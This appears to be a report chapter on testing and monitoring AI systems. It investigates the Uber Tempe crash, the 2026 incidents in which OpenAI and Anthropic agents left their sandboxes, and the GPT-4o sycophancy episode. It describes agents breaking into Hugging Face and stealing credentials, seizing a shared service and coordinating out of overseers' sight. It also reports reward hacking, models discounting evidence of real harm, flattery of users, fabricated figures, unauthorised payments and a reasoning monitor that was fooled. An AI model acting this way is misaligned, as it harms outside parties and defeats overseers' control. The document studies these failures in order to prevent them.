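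Most public information about what companies do comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI has reported pauses in training and a delayed release, and Anthropic has reported a postponed run. These reports have some credibility because delays are expensive and staff could easily contradict a false account. But companies choose which decisions to announce, and nobody outside knows how many reviews ended in approval despite someone's objections.

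Interviews provide a partial check on companies' internal reviews. According to Exame, the news site Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that unreleased models were more capable than any public one but had become harder to control in internal tests, and that some might never be released. The companies had debated keeping future models in the laboratory or stopping the training of more advanced ones, though neither had announced such a decision for a whole generation of models. The interviews suggest that test results reach decision-makers, but they are less useful for learning whether a particular review took place on time or whether the red team had enough access.

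What ordinary businesses do is even harder to judge from company policies, because a firm that rents a model, like the shop, usually has no duty to publish its policy. The red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed varied, so two firms with the same policy may do different work.

The Illinois law comes closest to checking whether companies do what they promise. From 2028, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they have complied with the law, including its requirements for their safety frameworks. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law of its kind. An auditor can verify that a company ran a test by the date in its framework, but will have little to verify if the company only promised testing "as appropriate".

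## Investigations of failures during testing

Accidents can happen even when a company runs every test on time. Investigators work backwards from the harm to the decisions that allowed it, and ask who could have noticed the problem. In each of the four cases below, an AI system did something harmful or unauthorised while its developer was still training or testing it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

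On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings 20 months later in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

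The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between these labels several times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

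The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second before responding. Engineers had built in this delay to avoid braking for false alarms. They had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

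Uber relied on the operator in the driving seat to make up for these gaps, but the operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the footage.

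Uber introduced the software faults at the design stage and made the decision about the crew later, when it was already testing on public roads. It could have found all of these problems without attacking the car. In a hazard analysis such as STPA, which maps who controls what, analysts would have asked what happens if the operator brakes too late and how a manager would learn that operators were not watching the road. Uber had assessed risks, but not well enough to connect the software's known limits with a bored operator. The crash exposed the problem, and Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months.

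### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. Thousands of copies worked as agents on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, each in an isolated virtual computer called a sandbox. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out of the sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material related to the exercises. They took passwords and other credentials and copied four private code repositories.

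METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

There had been warning signs for two months:

| Date | What happened | Response |
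|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages on a shared internal service | The messages continue |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices some of this activity | The activity continues into June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to ExploitGym | Staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared service fails, and staff find that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes testing on 7 July |
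| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announces a security incident on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert reveals an attack on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI starts to shut down the tests and finds the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents had internet access for 11 days before an alert on 19 July exposed them. Staff had decided to let the earlier test continue 22 days before that alert. Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned a second attack, on OpenAI's own computers, that had not contributed to the break-in. Staff connected the two when they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Without the second attack,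 OpenAI might have taken longer to learn that its models were responsible for the break-in.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. It paused some other training for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and kept its largest planned runs on hold until at least 18 August. OpenAI says it reviewed other suspended work case by case before allowing it to restart.

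One fault was in the design of the test environment. The sandboxes were supposed to be separate, but they all relied on a shared service, and many used the same password for it. METR notes that the software behind the service was not designed to keep its users apart. A reviewer who diagrammed the data flows, as in a STRIDE analysis, would have seen that every supposedly isolated agent connected to the same service.

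Another fault arose during training. When OpenAI reviewed the records, it found that training had sometimes rewarded the prototype for cheating and for exploring parts of the system it had no reason to touch. In one of the training runs it examined, this exploration became more common over time. Monitoring the model's reasoning during training could have revealed the trend, but OpenAI had concentrated such monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents.

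The tasks themselves made matters worse. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Checking that each task has a solution is ordinary quality control, and it would have removed much of the reason to cheat.

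### The training run in September

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training was supposed to identify a person from clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached the live internet. It then asked another company's chatbot questions, at least 20 according to Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*. The known harm was slight compared with July, but OpenAI had strengthened its security since then, and this time the training run had a safety case.

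According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the safety case rested on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first was wrong, but the second was right. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

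But the run did not stop automatically, as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. Detection time had fallen from 11 days to 15 minutes, so most of the remaining delay was in stopping the run. That delay could matter a great deal in a worse incident. The Decoder reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, a rate of more than 700 every two and a half hours.

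Engineers introduced the gap when they set up the training environment. Attacking the environment before the run might have revealed it, and rehearsing the emergency stop would probably have shown that it did not work. Afterwards, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and attacked the research environment by having teams of AI agents try to escape from it. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the set-up of OpenAI's own services, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet without being detected by its monitors.

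It is hard to say whether 11 days was long enough. Business Standard reports that OpenAI abandoned the model involved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several other weaknesses in a separate review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

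### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it announced on 30 July. It later found a fourth. All four happened in hacking exercises that an outside company, Irregular, had built for pre-release tests. Anthropic had told the models in writing that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

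Anthropic's September assessment describes what each model did:

| Model | Action | How the model treated the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong signs that they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
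| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided it was in a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software prevented it |

The last incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search had relied on AI agents and missed a set of records, which staff came across while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

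Spot checks would probably have missed the problem. According to TechSpot, the three incidents announced in July involved six runs. Someone who read a random 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. An alarm for internet traffic would have been far more effective, since no run was supposed to produce any.

### A fault in the environment or in the model?

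In all three cases from 2026, the models could reach something they were not supposed to reach. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, and it still believes they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The same kind of mistake affected OpenAI, which disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website in a test by Irregular. A misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet, and a fictional target turned out to have a real site's name.

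It is tempting to conclude that a design review could have found these faults and that a red team that attacked only the model would have missed them. The second half is mostly right, which is why Microsoft's red team urges testers to attack the whole system. The first half depends on the fault:

| Fault | Could reviewers find it in the plan? | Could testers find it by attacking only the model? | A direct check |
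|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents share a service | Yes | No | Trace every connection out of a sandbox |
| The shared software has unknown flaws | No, but they can limit the damage | No | Attack the environment |
| Someone leaves a connection open by mistake | No, because the plan forbids it | No | Try to open a website from inside before each run |
| The automatic stop fails | Only if the plan has no stop | No | Set off the alarm on purpose |
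| The model will attack systems outside its task | No | Yes, with a suitable scenario | Give it an exercise with no legitimate solution |

Design review would have been most useful at Uber and before the July incident, because in both cases the plan itself contained a fault. In September and in Anthropic's tests, the plan correctly ruled out internet access, but the environment did not match the plan. Reviewers who read only the plan would have approved it. They could still have helped by listing "no internet access" as an assumption and requiring someone to check it in the finished environment, which might take a few minutes.

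A competing view is that a properly trained model would have done no harm even with an open connection. Anthropic moved towards this view in September, after studying the incidents more closely. It now attributes them partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

The investigation's best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw about whether the systems were real. Clearer evidence led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system. So the information was available, and the model probably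 discounted that information because it was pursuing the task.

The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when researchers added hints that the attack was unauthorised. The internal model stopped on its own in the original incident but carried on in most of the repeated runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute is also evidence against explaining these failures by the test environment alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of the institute's tests, where the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Similarly, the September incident at OpenAI happened even though the reward signal already penalised the behaviour correctly.

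The test environment and the model can both be at fault, because each incident required an open connection and a model that would use it. The NTSB's findings on the Tempe crash likewise included both the operator's inattention and the company's failings. A developer planning upcoming tests should fix the environment first, because closing a connection stops every model from using it, including models with undiscovered faults. But closing the connection doesn't help a customer whose agent needs internet access to do its job.

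Customers have protections that these tests lacked. OpenAI found that its product's standard instructions and software could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during the exercises. In Anthropic's tests of its own safeguards, the filters against hacking that it ships with one of its models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and a second safeguard would have blocked two. But a new monitor that reads the models' reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated references to a simulation led it to classify the incident as having no real stakes.

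A different kind of model testing might have revealed the behaviour before any accident. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. At that rate, two runs would have had about a 96% chance of exposing the problem. The difficulty was thinking of the scenario, and Anthropic had never run a test with a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its pre-release checks found no sign of misbehaviour this serious.

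Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in roughly 30% of runs. Anthropic is cautious about this apparent improvement because the newer models caused harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they may behave differently in a real system. Anthropic also searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause.

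### How far to trust case reports

The alert of 27 June looks impossible to ignore because readers of the July timeline know how it ends. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. To judge whether the staff on call were careless, a reader would also need to know how many similar alerts had been harmless. If there were hundreds, stopping the tests each time would have been disruptive, though perhaps still worthwhile.

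Hindsight also makes new safeguards look more effective than they are. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But its engineers already knew what had happened in July when they expanded the system. The September incident was a fairer test because nobody knew the route in advance, and the alert still came within 15 minutes.

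Four cases are also too few to show how often each method works, and all four are failures. If a review led engineers to close a dangerous connection in another test environment before it caused an accident, there was probably no public report. Even if every company in this section had skipped a proper design review, that would not prove that reviews prevent accidents, because companies without accidents may have skipped them too. The published cases do not include everything that went wrong, either. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

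Most of the facts come from the companies responsible. The NTSB can demand evidence by subpoena and spent 20 months on a single crash, whereas METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticises the terms of their investigation, which OpenAI dictated. The investigation concentrated on about a week in July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the origin of the behaviour, or OpenAI's own handling of the affair.

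METR acknowledges other weaknesses. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important was removed without disclosure. METR took no payment, but it admits that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The investigators could not question the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away. They also had too many records to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

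OpenAI and the outside investigators at METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. METR found that they had worked out the required answers within hours, but wrongly expected the scoring program to disqualify any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. This matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not have removed that motive.

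Anthropic's case also shows why a company's first account should be treated with caution. Within about six weeks, Anthropic had added an incident and revised its explanation. It says it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. METR is now investigating all four incidents under an eight-week agreement that can be extended. The agreement gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information.

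## Problems found after release

Testing misses some faults, which appear only when the public starts using a system. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please "sycophancy". It can be dangerous when someone in distress asks for advice, and ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

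### The flattering update

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. They included better use of memory, fresher data, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran four kinds of check:

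| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly about harm by malicious users | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert staff | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |

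The experts were uneasy about the update, but none of them explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether their unease was reason enough to hold back an update with good scores, and it launched the update because trial users had responded well. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

A larger trial would probably not have caught the fault, because the trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. Red teamers playing malicious users could easily have missed it too, because it affected people who were not attacking the model. A design review of the test plan had a better chance of catching it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. Reviewers who checked which test covered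 each rule would have found the gap.

The roll-out finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy, said it would announce even subtle updates, and planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. The most important change is that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. This rule will be hard to apply if testers feel uneasy about most updates. OpenAI could record each tester's verdict on every update and later check whose concerns had predicted problems.

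### When to repeat each method

An assessment can be right on launch day and wrong six months later. Users do things that testers did not try, engineers add tools and permissions, and conditions outside the system change. The table shows which method to repeat first in each case, and what should trigger it:

| What changes | Repeat first | Then | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people use the system | Risk assessment | Tests of the new use | A new kind of request passes a set share of conversations, or several similar complaints arrive |
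| The model, its tools, permissions or data | Design review | Red teaming of the complete system | Someone proposes the change |
| Conditions outside the system | Risk assessment with new figures | Red teaming with new attacks | A figure passes the limit assumed in the assessment, a new attack becomes public, or a fixed date arrives |

OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o episode how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier. Similarly, the shop's customers might start asking the refund assistant whether a faulty heater is safe to switch on. A wrong answer could start a fire, and tests for refund fraud would not reveal that risk. The risk assessment has to come before red teaming because red teamers cannot look for failures until someone has decided which answers would be harmful.

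Operators can notice new uses only if conversations are reviewed. OpenAI has AI models review millions of them. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, and the models also found problems that users apparently had not noticed. But mood is a weak filter on its own. If it worsens in 5% of conversations, and those are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they still contain only about 10% of all violations. Mood would be an especially poor filter for flattery, which tends to improve it. Operators should therefore also review a random sample of conversations.

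A new permission may be dangerous because of how it combines with what the system can already do. Suppose the shop lets its assistant change delivery addresses. A fraudster could redirect a parcel to a friend, report it missing and claim a refund. Reviewers who looked only at the new feature might approve it, so they need the diagram of the whole system. Agents can also find access that nobody gave them, which a list of granted permissions would not include. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a model that was answering a routine question about earnings in a California county when it found an exposed API key, a kind of password for programs, and used it without authorisation. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up.

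Conditions can change after release even if nobody modifies the system. The shop's safety case allows for 500 hostile e-mails a month, of which 0.1% succeed at £200 each, for an expected loss of £100. If fraudsters hear about the assistant and send 800, the expected loss rises to £160, above the shop's tolerance. The analysts can see this from the mail count alone. If the fraudsters have also changed their methods, the red team needs to test again, because the 0.1% came from tests of older attacks.

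NIST's *Manage* recommends continual monitoring and red teaming "at a prescribed cadence", but leaves the interval to each organisation. A fixed schedule is useful for catching changes that nobody notices, but it cannot replace the other triggers. *Manage* is part of a playbook that NIST will update once it has revised the underlying AI risk management framework.

### How outsiders report flaws

Users, researchers and the owners of affected websites often find problems that the developer has missed. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues argue that the means of reporting flaws in general-purpose AI lag far behind those in software security, where many companies invite reports and some pay for them. They recommend three changes:

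- Researchers should use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of engagement, so that developers can reproduce flaws and decide which to fix first.
- Developers should accept reports about a broad range of flaws and offer a legal "safe harbour" that protects the researchers who send them.
- The industry should build shared channels that pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

Suppose a customer discovers that a certain sentence makes the refund assistant pay out. If the customer tells only the shop, the shop can block the sentence, but other businesses that rent the same model remain exposed. Users of other companies' models may also be exposed, because many attacks work on more than one model.

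The safe harbour is meant to encourage honest researchers to report flaws. A researcher who tests a product without permission may break its terms of use and risk a lawsuit or a closed account. That risk may keep honest people quiet about what they find, but it does not deter fraudsters. The protection needs limits. It should not cover downloading real customers' addresses, for example, because a researcher can demonstrate a flaw with an invented customer.

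Recent events support the case for outside reports. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public. Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and that company officials knew but had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Even if that is true, a website's owner has a reason to want to know about such an episode.

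### The 19 cases that OpenAI published

In September 2026, OpenAI adopted a procedure for publishing cases in which its models did something unintended. Any employee can propose a case, and technical staff decide whether to publish it (ITPro, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). By mid-October the company had published 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

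In one case, an internal model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning had included doubts about whether this was ethical. The AI grader did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem and marked some responses correct. In another case, a model paid for something on 26 June with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September.

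Several of these cases come from training or testing, so the collection is weaker evidence about customers' use than its size suggests. It is better evidence of how slowly a developer may discover problems in its own records. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May as the discovery date for at least three of the six cases that OpenAI published on 16 September. Three discoveries on one day suggest that someone was searching old records and that no alert had been raised when the events happened. Other developers could not learn from these cases until 114 days after that date. OpenAI now says that it will publish cases before it has fully fixed the behaviour, and that it monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic.

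The 19 cases can't be used to estimate how often models misbehave. OpenAI warns against this and says that the first reports were not comprehensive. It gives priority to new mechanisms and to findings that challenge assumptions, so it probably leaves out repeated examples of familiar faults. No one outside the company knows how many runs the cases came from. Nineteen cases in 10,000 runs would be alarming, but 19 in a billion might mean that the models behave well or that the monitors miss nearly all misbehavior.

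The shop would have the same difficulty with complaints. Suppose 12 customers in a month complain that the assistant wrongly refused a refund. If one in four affected customers complains, there were 48 wrong refusals, and if one in twenty does, there were 240. Out of 4,000 requests, that is a rate of 1.2% or 6%. Complaints could also double because the shop added a complaint button to its website. To find the true rate, someone has to check a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody complained about.

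### Utah's trial of AI prescribing

A pilot scheme in Utah includes this kind of checking from launch. On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The system scores the acne and chooses from a fixed list of creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the list has eight drugs. The scheme excludes severe acne and pills.

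| Patients | What the physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before it goes out |
| Up to the 500th | Review every prescription after the AI has issued it |
| Everyone after that | Check a sample of at least 10% |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) says physicians check the final sample weekly, while HealthDay says monthly. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the company can move to the next stage only if the physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions and the AI misses no "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not get the drug at all.

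One hundred patients are enough to reveal a very bad system, but not to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. If the true figure is exactly 96%, and each patient gets one prescription, the system has about a 79% chance of reaching 95% agreement in the first 100 cases. A system with twice as many disagreements, and so 92% agreement, would still have an 18% chance.

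Rare errors are much harder to find. If the physicians recognise every error they see, their chance of seeing at least one is:

| How often the error occurs | Among 100 patients | Among 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If the system made no serious errors on 500 patients, its true rate of serious errors could still be up to about 0.6%, by the arithmetic for error-free tests. The hard-stop requirement is weaker still, because only patients with a hard stop (a condition that rules out treatment, such as pregnancy or a weakened immune system) can test it. If these patients make up 5% of applicants, the first 100 applicants would include about five, and a system that caught all five could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. If it missed none among 500 applicants, the limit would be about 11%. The state could improve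 this cheaply by testing the system on several hundred invented patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system, a form of red teaming that puts no patient at risk.

In the last stage, physicians check 10% of prescriptions, so each mistake has only about a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample. If five of 5,000 prescriptions were seriously wrong, there is a 59% chance that physicians would miss all five. The sample is better at detecting a general decline. With 200 prescriptions a week, physicians would check 20. If agreement fell from 96% to 90%, expected disagreements would rise from about one a week to two, which could easily be chance. Over four weeks, they would rise from about three to eight, which should prompt someone to investigate.

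The pilot has other safeguards besides sampling. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins and can message a physician at any time. Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. These measures cover every patient, so they are more likely than a 10% sample to reveal a rare reaction, provided that the patient notices it and connects it with the cream.

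The plan also limits the harm an undetected error can do. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that acne creams are much less risky than many other drugs and mostly cause redness, dryness or peeling. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, replies that an AI practising medicine alone should meet the same high standards as a person, and doubts that it can. For eight creams, Wenus has the better argument, and the sample sizes are reasonable, but they would be too small for a drug with rare but dangerous side effects. Nolla is exploring prescriptions for birth control, and some contraceptive pills can in rare cases cause blood clots, a risk about which a sample of 500 patients would reveal little.

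Utah has set a stricter test for another company, Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion needs more than 98% agreement over 250 cases and then 99% over the next 1,000.

The AI and a physician may agree and both be wrong, for example if a patient's photographs are blurred or an answer is false. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may also be inclined to accept it. Judging the 96% agreement rate also requires knowing how often two physicians agree with each other. If they agree in 95% of cases, the AI does as well as a colleague would, but if they agree in 99.5%, it does much worse. Two physicians already review every prescription in the first stage, so Nolla could measure this by having each choose a treatment independently before seeing the AI's choice.

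The pilot's published stages include no comparison group of similar patients who see a doctor. If 3% of Nolla's patients develop a bad rash, the state won't know whether fewer would have done so under ordinary care. The state could randomly assign some applicants to a physician and compare the results after three months. A critique of an earlier Utah pilot in *JAMA Health Forum*, cited by TechRepublic, called for independent evaluation and public reports on performance. The state's October announcement, listed in Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*, mentions partnerships with outside evaluators, which could provide the independent evaluation.

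### Switching a system off

NIST advises organisations to withdraw a system when it reaches the end of its life, when its risks exceed their tolerance, or when they cannot fix a problem in time. They should plan for this while the system still works. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o within a day because it still had a working version. The shop would need staff who can process refunds by hand, or a replacement system ready to use.

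Design review is the most useful method when a system is being replaced, because the main task is to trace what depends on the old system and what that system can still access. The shop should cancel the old assistant's access to the payment company, and a tester should then try the old password to confirm it no longer works. Before customers move to the successor, engineers can give both systems the same past e-mails, compare their decisions, and rerun every attack that ever succeeded. The successor needs its own risk assessment because it may refuse a different group of honest customers.

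The shop has to compromise on how long it keeps stored data. NIST recommends preserving material for investigations and legal review, and OpenAI discovered in September what its models had done in June only because it still had the records. But old logs contain customers' addresses and complaints, which a thief could steal from a server that nobody maintains. The shop could keep the payment decisions until the period for disputing them has passed, delete personal details it no longer needs, and name one person to delete the rest on a fixed date.
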